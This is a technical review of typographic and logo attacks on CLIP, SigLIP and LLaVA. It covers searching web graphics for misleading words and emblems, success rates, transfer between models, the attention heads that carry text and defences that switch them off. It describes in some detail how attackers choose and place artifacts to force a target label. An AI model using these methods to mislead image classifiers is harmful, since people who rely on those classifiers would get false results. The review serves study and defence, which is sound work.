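With 87,000 candidates, some useless ones will look good by luck. Suppose that a candidate has no real influence, and that each picture has a 5% chance of going to the target class once anything is pasted onto it. The probability that at least five of ten pictures go there is

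$$P(X \geq 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.000064$$

If all 87,000 candidates succeeded only at the chance rate of 5%, about five or six would still score at least 5 out of 10. Based on the search scores alone, their success rate would appear to be 50% or more. If the chance rate were 10%, about 140 candidates would score that high.

Qraitem and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring the final success rates on separate pictures, where the lucky candidates would drop to about 5% on average. Even with only ten new pictures, the probability that any of the five or six candidates would again score at least 5 out of 10 is about 1 in 3,000.

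High scores by luck are mainly a problem in tasks with two labels. With four age groups and ten pictures per class, the search tests each candidate on 30 pictures from other classes. The probability that at least one of 87,000 useless candidates flips half of them is about 1 in 5 million. This estimate assumes the pictures are independent and equally easy to flip. In practice, a few pictures near the boundary may flip with almost any artifact while the rest never do, which makes a high score by luck even less likely.

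As with *SLANT*, using separate test pictures can't rule out that an artifact misleads the classifier because of a quirk in one encoder. Testing the artifact on a different encoder is a better check.

### Words, logos and combinations

Averaged over models and tasks, words had the highest success rates and raised confidence the most, followed by logos with letters and then symbol-only logos. In their conference slides, Qraitem and colleagues report that their searched words did better than an earlier attack that used the written name of the target class.

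A word like "senors" could do better than "senior" because the search could pick the best of thousands of candidates and a good position for it, while the earlier attack used a word fixed in advance. A typical non-matching word could still be much weaker than the class name. OpenAI's team had a similar result with words chosen by looking at neurons, where "trash" succeeded far more often than "shark".

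The three types of attack ranked differently in image retrieval. In their supplement, Qraitem and colleagues report a test on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, where the model had to find the best caption for each picture. The attack success rates were 83.4% for logos with text, 63.8% for symbol-only logos and 63.4% for text alone. One possible reason is that many of the words found for classification are spelled almost like a class name. That should help less when the target is a whole sentence, because one word can resemble only a small part of it.

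The retrieval result shows that logos can be as effective as words, at least for some tasks. It is hard to conclude more because the supplement gives the three figures in a single paragraph that omits which captions the attack targeted, how many captions the model chose from and which model it was.

Combining two kinds of artifact raised the success rate further, to nearly 100% in some cases where one of the two was text. Qraitem and colleagues conclude that text and graphics reinforce each other rather than acting as independent cues. Their results could also occur if the two effects on the score only added up, because success rates can rise steeply even then.

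A word and a logo together can flip more pictures to the target class than their separate rates combined, even if neither makes the other more effective. In a task with two labels, for example, the scaled score of the correct class might lead the target's by 3 on average, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A word raises the target's score by 3 relative to the correct class, and a logo raises it by 2. Among the pictures that the classifier gets right without them, the word alone flips 46% and the logo alone flips 26%. If the two effects add up to 5, the pair flips 83%, which is more than the two separate rates combined. Showing that the word and logo reinforce each other would require comparing the shift in the score from the pair with the sum of the two separate shifts.

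### Position, size and transparency

Text worked best at the top centre of the picture, where its success rate reached 70%. Logos with letters also worked best there, but position mattered less for them, and least for symbol-only logos. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from web pictures, which often have headlines or labels near the top. The smaller effect for symbol-only logos fits this explanation, since a symbol can't be a headline. The effect of position could also come from the test pictures, because many were faces, and the top centre of a portrait is close to the face without covering the eyes or mouth. Separate results for faces and aircraft at each position would help decide between these explanations.

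In the main experiments, the artifacts were fully opaque and a tenth of the image's size. In the supplement, their success rates fell as the artifacts shrank to a fortieth of the image's size or faded to 10% opacity. Symbol-only logos lost their effect fastest. Text remained the most effective, and Qraitem and colleagues consider it a serious threat even when it is barely visible.

Westerhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in their sticky-note photographs, where accuracy across 99 models was lower when the note filled more of the picture. They didn't photograph each object with notes of several sizes, though, so a large note could also mean that the object was small or partly out of view.

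### Why faces had higher success rates

Success rates were higher for the face tasks than for aircraft and countries, especially with text. Qraitem and colleagues suggest this may be because text on the web often appears with people, which could create more associations between words and human characteristics. They also suggest that success rates may be lower for aircraft because recognising them depends on fine visual details that a pasted word doesn't affect.

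The number of labels may be a simpler explanation. The face tasks had two to four labels. The country pictures came from Country211, which covers 211 countries, and aircraft collections also have many classes. Suppose an artifact disturbs the embedding enough to make 30% of the answers wrong, and that the wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining labels. The share that happens to land on the target class is then:

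| Labels on the list | Share of pictures moved to the target by disturbance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 211 | 0.14% |

With two labels, any error counts as a success for the attacker, whereas with many labels the artifact has to raise the target above every other label. The artifacts in the study did push images toward particular classes, so disrupting the classification can't explain all of their success, but the number of labels would still affect the comparison.

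A fair test would be to repeat the search on the country task with only two countries, such as Japan and Brazil. If the success rate rose to the level of the face tasks, the number of options would explain most of the difference, leaving little to attribute to a link between text and people. Until someone runs this test, the results are weak evidence that CLIP is especially easy to mislead about people. For someone running such a system, the important result is that CLIP is easy to mislead in the kind of task people usually set it for faces.

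### When the artifact is a real emblem

Some artifacts have an obvious and legitimate link to the target class. The published examples include the Airbus logo for "Airbus", a graphic with the word "Smile!" for "smiling", and moustaches and the usual gender symbols for "man" and "woman". Other examples are much harder to explain. The emblems of two basketball teams, the Portland Trail Blazers and the Atlanta Hawks, pushed pictures toward "Boeing", and a Wi-Fi icon pushed them toward "Airbus".

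An Airbus logo on an aircraft's tail helps a classifier identify the aircraft, just as the Apple logo helps it identify a product in a catalogue. The link between a basketball emblem and Boeing has no such benefit. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that the emblems' circular and wing-like shapes may cause the link.

The reported success rates don't separate these cases. If a class's own emblems succeed much more often than the other logos, the average for symbol-only logos would overstate how well unrelated logos work. *SLANT* used a manual check to remove logos that depict the class. A similar check here that also removed the class's own emblems would give a separate rate for logos like the basketball emblems. That rate would be better evidence of spurious associations.

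### CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA

Qraitem and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with SigLIP and with LLaVA, a generative vision-language model. Every kind of artifact misled CLIP most often. SigLIP and LLaVA were misled moderately less often, at about equal rates.

SigLIP replaces CLIP's softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image and caption. With $z_{ij} = 1$ if image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together, $z_{ij} = -1$ if they don't, and $b$ for a learned constant, the loss for one such decision is

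$$\ell_{ij} = \log\left(1 + e^{-z_{ij}(\alpha s_{ij} + b)}\right)$$

Qraitem and colleagues suggest that making these decisions independently might limit how strongly spurious associations build up. However, an encoder can still lower the loss by reading the text in a picture. In the earlier batch of 100 mugs with different slogans, an encoder that can't read has to give all 100 captions the same probability of matching a picture, and the best choice is 1%. The loss for that picture is then 4.6 for the true caption plus about 1.0 for the 99 wrong ones combined. An encoder that reads the slogan can bring both terms close to 0.

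The training data could also explain much of the difference between CLIP and SigLIP. In the sticky-note test by Westerhoff and colleagues, three models with image encoders of the same size (ViT-B/16) got the following shares of the objects right despite the misleading word:

| Model | Accuracy with the misleading word |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 39.7% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| SigLIP | 81.4% |

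The first two models use the same loss, but they differ by more than twice as much as the LAION model and SigLIP do. OpenAI's models did worst at every size in this test. Qraitem and colleagues used OpenAI's model to represent CLIP's loss, so part of the apparent effect of the loss may come from OpenAI's data. Westerhoff and colleagues also compared two pairs of models trained on the same data. The SigLIP version was 1 percentage point more accurate than the CLIP version in the smaller pair and 12 points more accurate in the larger one. This is some evidence that the loss itself matters, but two pairs are too few to settle the question.

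LLaVA uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, so its lower rates must come from the rest of the model, from its further training or from the way it answers. Qraitem and colleagues credit its further training on curated photographs, which contain few logos.

### Larger encoders or smaller patches?

Qraitem and colleagues also compared three image encoders, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and found that text attacks worked more often on the largest. They attribute this to larger encoders being better at reading. But the encoders also differ in patch size. A ViT divides the image into square patches, and the number at the end of its name is the width of a patch in pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 49 patches in ViT-B/32, 196 in ViT-B/16 and 256 in ViT-L/14. Smaller patches should make letters easier to tell apart, even if the encoder is no larger.

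The sticky-note results can be compared in more detail because many of the 99 models share training data. The table shows accuracy with the misleading word present, so a lower figure means the model is easier to mislead. MetaCLIP is Meta's attempt to reconstruct the dataset that OpenAI used.

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
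| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% | 66.8% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% | 62.5% |
| DataComp | 79.3% | 68.4% | 60.4% |

Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 makes the patches smaller but hardly changes the size of the encoder. Accuracy fell by 5 to 21 points in four of the five rows and rose by 5 points in the LAION-400M row. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 makes the encoder much larger but the patches only slightly smaller. With that change, accuracy did not fall for OpenAI's model and fell by 1 to 8 points for the other four.

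Size may therefore matter a little, but the effect doesn't continue in larger encoders. Among the LAION-2B models with 14-pixel patches, the largest (ViT-bigG) got 70.9%, compared with 62.5% for ViT-L. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and loss of accuracy across all 99 models, and concluded that smaller patches generally make a model easier to mislead. The words in this test matched a class, so the results may not fully apply to non-matching text. The results also have little bearing on symbol-only logos, which don't require reading.

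### How much does the training data matter?

Qraitem and colleagues found that attacks succeeded only slightly less often against a model trained on DataComp than against one trained on LAION, and concluded that curating the dataset has minimal effect. They describe the LAION data as uncurated, but LAION had already filtered its image-text pairs by CLIP score. The study therefore compares two ways of filtering, and doesn't show how often attacks would succeed if the training data were unfiltered or filtered very differently.

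Westerhoff and colleagues tested models that are better suited to this question. Other researchers had trained the same encoder, ViT-B/16, on different selections from one pool of 1.28 billion web pairs called CommonPool, using the same amount of training each time. Accuracy with the misleading word varied by more than 20 points:

| How the pairs were selected | Accuracy with the misleading word |
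|---|---|
| Captions that overlap with ImageNet's class names | 91.8% |
| Images similar to ImageNet's | 91.0% |
| No selection | 88.7% |
| DataComp's filter | 80.1% |
| LAION's filter | 79.2% |
| High CLIP score, using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 71.2% |

The DataComp and LAION filters gave almost equal results, consistent with the small difference Qraitem and colleagues found. But selecting pairs by CLIP score lowered accuracy by 17.5 points compared with no selection. All six models were about 98% accurate when the notes were blank, so failure to recognise the objects doesn't explain the differences.

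This supports the earlier suspicion that filtering by CLIP score passes on CLIP's sensitivity to text. It is stronger evidence than a comparison between LAION and another dataset, because the pool, the encoder and the amount of training stayed the same. The gap was still 17 points in ViT-L/14 models trained about ten times as long on a larger version of the pool, with 74.7% for no selection and 57.6% for selection by CLIP score. This makes it less likely that the gap exists only because models trained on unfiltered data learn to read more slowly.

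These results are about words that name a class. Running the search on the CommonPool models could show whether the same filters affect searched artifacts. Symbol-only logos would be the most informative, because selecting pictures by CLIP score may favour those with a recognisable brand as well as those with readable text.

### Do the artifacts work on other models?

Because an attacker may not have access to the target model, Qraitem and colleagues searched for artifacts with one model and tested them on others. All three kinds of artifact transferred well, with success rates of up to 90%. Success rates dropped most on SigLIP, although many of the artifacts still worked.

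We should expect misleading words to transfer between models. If "senors" works because it looks like "senior", it should work on any classifier that can read text in images and has "senior" among its labels. Transfer of symbol-only logos is more informative. A quirk in one encoder's weights is unlikely to recur in an encoder that started from different random weights, so the logos that transfer probably exploit something the models share, such as associations in web data or a visual resemblance between the logo and the class. We can't tell which from transfer alone, because any encoder that recognises colours could link a red-and-white design to Japan.

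*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes nearly blank images computed so that a particular encoder scores them as very similar to a chosen target. Images made for CLIP's ViT-B/16 succeeded 93.9% of the time on that encoder, but only 1.1% on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 0.6% on DINOv3. Artifacts found on the web transfer much better, perhaps because a search can only choose among graphics that people made for other people, while an optimiser can produce patterns that affect only the encoder it was run on.

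### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the search. The closest newer study, *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), cites the artifact attacks but uses another method. The method keeps an existing logo's outline and adjusts its colours, position and size separately for each picture. The aim is to make CLIP choose a given target class from 30 or 31 candidates, on both an ordinary photograph and a matching infrared image. As a control, the researchers pasted random patches onto the same pictures. The table shows how often each method produced the target class on the ordinary photographs.

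| Model | Picture collection | Random patch | Optimised logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | RGBDT500 | 0.0% | 45.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LasHeR | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | COCO | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | CrowdHuman | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | Mixed | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | Mixed | 1.3% | 46.4% |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-g/14 | Mixed | 0.0% | 61.8% |

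Pasting a random patch onto a picture almost never made the classifier choose one particular class out of about 30. High success rates in tasks with many labels are therefore unlikely to result from the disturbance alone. This is weaker evidence for the face tasks, where a random error is much more likely to produce the target class.

The results for the optimised logos are weaker evidence about spurious associations because, in the published examples, the logos depict the target class, such as Evernote's elephant for "elephant" and Ferrari's horse for "horse". Labelling a picture "elephant" because it contains a drawing of an elephant is a different kind of error from labelling it "Boeing" because of a basketball emblem. Zhang and colleagues also optimised the logos separately for each model, so their results don't show whether a logo optimised for one model would work on another. As in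 the earlier work, placement mattered. When the researchers fixed the logo's position and size, success on both images of a pair fell from 71% to 49%.

The available tests of SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP released in 2025, use text that matches class names. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared four SigLIP 2 encoders with several CLIP models on photographs of objects with wrong labels attached and on ImageNet pictures with wrong class names added. SigLIP 2 was more accurate than CLIP in both cases. CLIP models fine-tuned to resist pixel noise did worse than ordinary CLIP, with an accuracy of 31.6% on the photographs with attached labels. Training a model to resist noise therefore doesn't make it resist added words, and may even make it more vulnerable to them.

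Jia and colleagues suggest that SigLIP 2 benefits from more varied training data, but they didn't test the data separately from the loss or the encoder. Their results also don't show how SigLIP 2 would respond to artifacts chosen to mislead it. The original SigLIP was fairly resistant to handwritten class names in the sticky-note test, yet the search still found words and logos that misled it. The search code is public, so running it on SigLIP 2 would be straightforward.

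## What happens inside the image encoder when it meets a word or a logo?

In CLIP's image encoder, a few components called attention heads carry much of the information about written words into the final embedding. Several research groups have located such heads or related features and switched them off. This restores much of the accuracy lost when a misleading class name appears in the image, and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by a percentage point or less. It also makes the encoder worse at reading. Almost all of these tests used text that named one of the classes. No published study appears to have tested whether the same heads carry information about logos that contain only symbols, so it isn't known whether switching them off would help against those logos.

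### From a corner of the picture to the embedding

Most current CLIP models use a vision transformer (ViT) as their image encoder. The ViT turns each patch of the picture into a vector and adds another vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture. A series of layers then updates all the vectors, and the model computes the embedding from the final class token alone. A word in the corner of the picture can therefore change the classification only if information about it reaches the class token.

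Attention heads move that information. Each layer has a dozen or more of them, and each head takes a weighted average over the patches and adds the result to the class token. With $a_{hj}$ for the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $j$, and $v_{hj}$ for the vector it extracts from that patch, the class token $c$ becomes

$$c' = c + \sum_h \sum_{j} a_{hj}\, v_{hj}$$

The weights of each head add up to 1, including the weight on the class token itself ($j = 0$), so a head can put most of its weight there and take little from the picture.

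Suppose a logo covers 10 of the 196 patches in ViT-B/16. An attention head that weights all patches equally takes about 5% of its output from the logo, but a head that puts 80% of its weight on those ten patches takes most of its output from them, whatever the rest of the picture shows. A few heads like this can give a small logo a large effect on the embedding.

### Removing spelling from the embedding

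The first attempt to separate reading from seeing left the heads alone and worked on the finished embeddings. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that reduces CLIP's embeddings, of both images and texts, from 512 numbers to 256. They trained it to keep a photograph close to its class name and to the same photograph with a string written on it, and to push pictures of writing away from the text they spell. They also kept $W$ nearly orthogonal, so that it discards some directions without distorting the others much. If a written word adds a vector $t$ to the embedding $u$, then

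$$W(u + t) = Wu + Wt$$

and the word has no effect when $Wt = 0$, which means that $t$ lies entirely in the discarded directions.

The matrix removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to read, cutting its success at matching pictures of real words to the right strings from 76.3% to 1.4%. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. But accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the matrix only partly separated reading from object recognition. Some directions in the embedding probably serve both, although halving the number of dimensions could also explain part of the loss.

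A second matrix, trained to do the opposite, preserved CLIP's ability to read words but lowered its ImageNet accuracy to 0.2%. Reading worked best when this matrix reduced the embedding to only 64 numbers, which suggests that spelling takes up a fairly small part of the embedding.

### The heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where written words enter the class token. After each layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to name the object and one to name the word written on the picture. The object classifier improved gradually from layer to layer. The word classifier did badly in the first half of the encoder, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% accuracy at the end.

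To find the heads responsible, they wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. For one picture, the score of head $h$ is

$$T_h = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_{hj}}{\sum_{j \geq 1} a_{hj}}$$

Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the encoder.

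Hufe and colleagues then went down the ranking and set each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy on pictures with wrong class names, and stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point. This switched off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each of the four larger models.

A high attention score doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so the researchers also gradually moved the selected heads' attention weight from the patches to the class token. The more weight they moved, the less the written word influenced the answer. The top-ranked head in ViT-B seems to shift its weight in a similar way without intervention. It gives more weight to the patches when a picture contains text and less when it doesn't. It also responded strongly to some unaltered ImageNet photographs, which turned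 out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

### Finding the heads without class labels

A head can attend to the patches that contain text and still extract something else from them, such as the background colour. Two methods from one group, published in 2026, therefore also account for what the head extracts.

The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* draws random directions $r$ in the space of a head's outputs. With $o_h$ for the head's whole output and $z_{hj}$ for the raw score that the softmax turns into the weight $a_{hj}$, it computes

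$$\frac{\partial (o_h \cdot r)}{\partial z_{hj}} = a_{hj}\,(v_{hj} - o_h) \cdot r$$

This value is large when the head attends to patch $j$ and that patch adds more in direction $r$ than the average patch. The method keeps the positive values and calculates what share of them comes from patches with text.

Random directions can reveal text even if nobody knows what each direction means. Averaged over many random directions, the positive part of this expression is proportional to $a_{hj}\,\|v_{hj} - o_h\|$. The score therefore roughly measures how much attention the text receives, multiplied by how much the text's vectors differ from the head's overall output.

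The search takes under a minute per model and uses 1,280 pictures with added text. It covers only the last fifth of the layers and selects heads that stand out from others in the same layer. To switch off a head, the researchers move all of the class token's attention in that head onto the class token itself. On RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 pictures with misleading text, switching off just 4 heads in ViT-H/14 raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%. Switching off 15 raised it to 76.3%, and switching off 24 gave no further gain.

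The group's other method, from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random directions with learned features. The group trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector as the sum of a few features from a large learned set. One can then examine each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

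For an object feature, these pictures look alike, for example because they all show Siamese cats. For a text feature, they may share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Liu and colleagues measured this with a clarity score, the average similarity between the embeddings of a feature's $N$ top pictures:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

Heads whose features have low clarity are the candidates for switching off. This selection doesn't even require pictures with added text.

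As a control, Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of late heads in each of five models. On pictures with misleading text, the average change in accuracy over the 20 sets ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 percentage points across the models. Switching off the heads selected for low clarity raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. On clean pictures, the random sets lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, compared with at most 3.3 for the selected heads. The choice of heads therefore matters, although in the largest model the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected one on pictures with misleading text.

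The three methods probably switch off different heads. In ViT-B, the head that ranked highest by attention to text is about halfway through the encoder, outside the range that the two later methods searched. Yet all three methods raised ViT-B's accuracy on the photographs with handwritten labels to at least 85%. Information about the text may pass through several stages before it reaches the embedding, so that interrupting any one stage blocks much of it.

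### Switching off single features

A head can have more than one function, so switching off individual features might be more precise than switching off whole heads. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried this on ViT-B/32. They selected features in the last layer that were more active when class names appeared on the pictures, then added other features that pointed in similar directions. Together these made up 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1%. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on the photographs with handwritten labels from 54% to 79%, but accuracy on two other collections rose by only 6 and 4 points.

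A feature that responds to text doesn't necessarily influence the classification. *From What to How* therefore estimates the effect of each feature on a particular score. With $f_k$ for the activation of feature $k$ and $s$ for the similarity between a picture and a class description, the estimate is

$$R_k \approx f_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_k}$$

This is roughly how much the similarity would fall without the feature. The method found hundreds of features with unexpected influence, some linked to visible text or quirks of the dataset.

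### What the interventions recover and what they cost

Researchers have tested all these methods on the photographs with handwritten labels that Materzyńska and colleagues collected. For the methods that switch off heads, the figures are averages over five models.

| What the method removes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in the final embedding | 49.4% | 77.2% | −6.3 points |
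| Heads found by attention to text | 51.2% | 70.7% | −0.2 points |
| Heads found with random directions | 51.3% | 78.7% | −0.5 points |
| Heads whose features have low clarity | 45.6% | 82.4% | −1.0 points |
| The same heads, only when unusually active | 45.6% | 76.8% | −0.2 points |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 54% | 79% | −0.7 points |

Small differences between the rows mean little. The collection has fewer than 200 photographs, and the two studies from the same group report different starting accuracies for what should be the same five models. The clean pictures also come from all of ImageNet in the first and last rows but from a 100-class subset in the others.

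When Hufe and colleagues wrote wrong class names on the images in that 100-class subset, average accuracy fell from 81.2% to 52.3%. Switching off the heads raised it to 72.4%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Blurring the text before the images reached the encoder worked better in every model.

They also measured how much reading ability the models lost, which the two later head studies did not. The task was to choose, from a short list, the word shown in a cropped photograph. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. The larger model could still read many of the words, so some information about the text must reach the class token through other heads.

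Losing the ability to read text matters little in some applications, such as classifying skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP-based classifier for this task. On one collection of images, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Do the same heads carry non-matching words?

The misleading text names one of the available classes in the table's photographs and in the other collections these studies used to measure recovery under attack. The main exception is a less prominent result from Materzyńska and colleagues, who wrote random letters or words from a dictionary of about 200,000 on ImageNet pictures, so very few of the strings can have named a class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. After they applied the matrix that removes spelling, accuracy on the pictures with strings was 40.6%, about 10 points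 lower than on clean pictures with the same matrix applied.

The projection therefore also reduced the effect of non-matching text. Some of the remaining loss may come from letters covering the object, which changing the embedding can't undo. The strings were random, so the experiment doesn't show how the projection would affect words like "senors" that were chosen because they mislead the classifier.

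Liu and colleagues found indirect evidence that the heads may respond to anything that looks like writing, whether or not it can be read. They ranked heads by their response to real words along the edge of a picture, then repeated the ranking with scrambled letter shapes. The two rankings were almost identical in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79).

Individual features inside the heads can be much more specific. The researchers distributed 100 different words across a set of pictures and examined the text features in a late layer of ViT-B/16. For 69% of these features, at least half of the ten pictures that activated the feature most strongly contained the same word.

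If this is right, switching off the heads should weaken the effect of "senors" and "katsu" about as much as that of "senior" and "Japan", because the encoder has to process "katsu" as writing before it can link the word to Japan. Nobody appears to have tested this with words found by search.

### Two possible routes for a logo

The heads that carry text might also process symbol-only logos, which often have flat colours and sharp edges, like printed letters, and often appear next to a brand name on the web. Alternatively, these logos might activate the features that recognise ordinary objects and symbols. For example, a red-and-green emblem could activate a feature for traffic lights without involving the text heads.

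The two routes lead to different predictions for a defence that disables reading:

| Artifact | If logos use the text heads | If logos use object and symbol features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name or misspelling | Much weaker | Much weaker |
| Logo with letters | Much weaker | Weaker only as far as the letters matter |
| Symbol-only logo | Much weaker | About as strong as before |

A logo could also act through both routes. In the earlier dog photograph example, the artifact turned a lead of 3 for "dog" into a lead of 2 for "iPod", a shift of 5 in the scaled scores. If a share $q$ of this shift passes through certain heads, switching them off leaves a shift of $5(1-q)$, and "dog" wins again when $q$ exceeds 40%. The probability of "dog" rises to 82% if $q$ is 70%, while "iPod" stays at 88% if $q$ is zero.

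The closest evidence comes from a test by Liu and colleagues, who replaced the text at the edge of the picture with a texture, a solid rectangle or a blank border. They checked whether the ranking of heads from each type of mark predicted how much accuracy recovered when they switched off one head at a time. In ViT-H/14, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.39 for real or scrambled writing but at most 0.175 for the other marks. In ViT-B/16, it was about 0.55 for solid and blank borders, close to the 0.57 for real words, but only 0.37 for the texture.

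In the smaller model, some of the heads that carry text also respond to plain borders, so switching those heads off might also weaken the effect of symbol-only logos. This looks less likely in the larger model. But a plain rectangle is a poor substitute for a logo, because it has no distinctive shape and doesn't represent a brand.

The encoder recognises objects in clean pictures almost as well without the text heads, so it should also still respond to an emblem that resembles an object. This is another reason to expect that some logos would still mislead the classifier. In larger models, symbol-only logos therefore probably depend mostly on object and symbol features. The Apple logo is harder to predict, because CLIP may have learned it together with the printed brand name. The logos that Qraitem and colleagues found are varied enough that different ones may well rely on different features.

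Studies of CLIP's features don't yet show whether the same heads carry a brand's name and its logo. The text features that Liu and colleagues examined respond to product labels and watermarks, but in their examples the features respond to the lettering. No published study appears to have located a feature for a particular brand or for logos in general. Even a feature that responds to both a brand's name and its logo wouldn't show that the same heads carry them, because the two routes could meet late in the encoder, as the finance neuron's response to both dollar signs and piggy banks suggests.

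Existing tools could answer the question. Hufe and colleagues have released versions of five CLIP models with the text heads switched off. One could find misleading symbol-only logos with an unmodified model, then compare how far they shift the scores in both versions. A small pasted photograph of the target object would serve as a control. If the photograph also shifted the modified model's scores less, the heads would be carrying information about pasted objects in general. The method from *From What to How* could then show which features raise the score for "Boeing" when someone pastes in a basketball emblem, and whether photographs of wings activate the same features.

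The search through web images could also be run on the modified model, because it needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients. Hufe and colleagues considered it infeasible to test attacks designed to get around their defence, because gradients can't be used to optimise a written word. If the search still found many symbol-only logos that mislead the modified model, those logos would have to work without the heads they switched off.

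## Do larger models that write text about images make the same mistakes?

They can, though usually less often than CLIP. Logos chosen to mislead CLIP also changed how LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, judged people's character. Misleading words affect many of these models too, but those with larger or better language models tend to resist them. Unlike CLIP, generative models can also report a brand's name as visible text when the picture contains only its symbol. The tests of misleading text and logos used models released in 2025 or earlier.

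### From the encoder to a written answer

A generative vision-language model usually has three parts. The image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$, typically one per patch. A small network called the projector converts each of these into a vector $z_i$ of the kind the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then takes the converted vectors together with a question $q$ and writes its answer piece by piece:

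$$z_i = P(v_i), \qquad p(\text{answer}) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_N, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The language model gets no other information about the picture. If CLIP learned to represent a red-and-white design similarly to photographs of Japan, the projector can pass that similarity on. The language model also has its own associations, so once it has recognized the word "katsu", it can connect the word to Japan even if CLIP does not.

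There are also reasons to expect fewer errors. CLIP's classifier compresses the picture into one embedding, whereas the language model gets a vector for each patch and a question that indicates which part matters. The language model can also mention both the apple and the note taped to it.

Qu and Xie looked for signs that CLIP's associations carry over to larger models built on it. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5 (2023) on a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M, so they knew which captions the encoder had learned from. The model answered more accurately when the words in the question and answer often appeared together in LAION captions, with a correlation of 0.70 on questions about text in images and 0.62 on a more general set. The model also tended to answer "Yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, whether or not that was correct.

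Qu and Xie conclude that CLIP's weakness carries over to models built on it. That is plausible, but words that appear together in captions also tend to appear together in other sentences, so the language model could have learned the same associations from text. Retraining only the encoder, on captions in which different words appear together, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Logos chosen on CLIP and tested on LLaVA

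*SLANT* tests this more directly. Qraitem and colleagues searched for logos that made LLaVA's CLIP encoder assign negative adjectives to faces. They pasted up to four of them onto each photograph and asked LLaVA questions such as "is this person (1) Greedy or (2) Generous?" LLaVA chose the negative adjective more often as they added more logos.

The language model played no part in choosing the logos, so this is good evidence that an effect found in the encoder can reach the written answer. But such questions have no right answer, so a small influence may be enough to change the response, as it was for CLIP. In the published example, the negative adjective is also option 1, and a model confused by the logos might default to the first option. Testing LLaVA with random logos and with the options in both orders could rule this out. In the team's 2025 search, artifacts also misled LLaVA on tasks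 with right answers, though less often than they misled CLIP.

Judgements of character may be harder to shift in other models. *StylisticBias* (2026) tested six models on synthetic faces, changing one visual attribute at a time. A few cues caused most of the bias. Judgements such as whether someone was poor changed the most, while judgements of personality were fairly stable. Larger models responded to the same cues, but less strongly. These results don't show how the models would respond to a logo.

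The effect also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues gave generative models pictures containing logos they had recoloured to mislead CLIP. Captions worsened by 14.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for LLaVA-1.6 (2024), while answers to questions worsened by only 4.4 and 1.8 points. This may be because a caption covers whatever stands out in the picture, while a question can direct the model away from the logo.

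### Reading a brand name that isn't there

In *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models report text in logos that have none. The table shows how often each model correctly reported no text in symbol-only logos and how often it correctly read logos made of text.

| Model | No text reported in symbol-only logos | Text logos read correctly |
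|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 47.3% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B (2025) | 44.4% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B (2024) | 33.9% | 99.5% |

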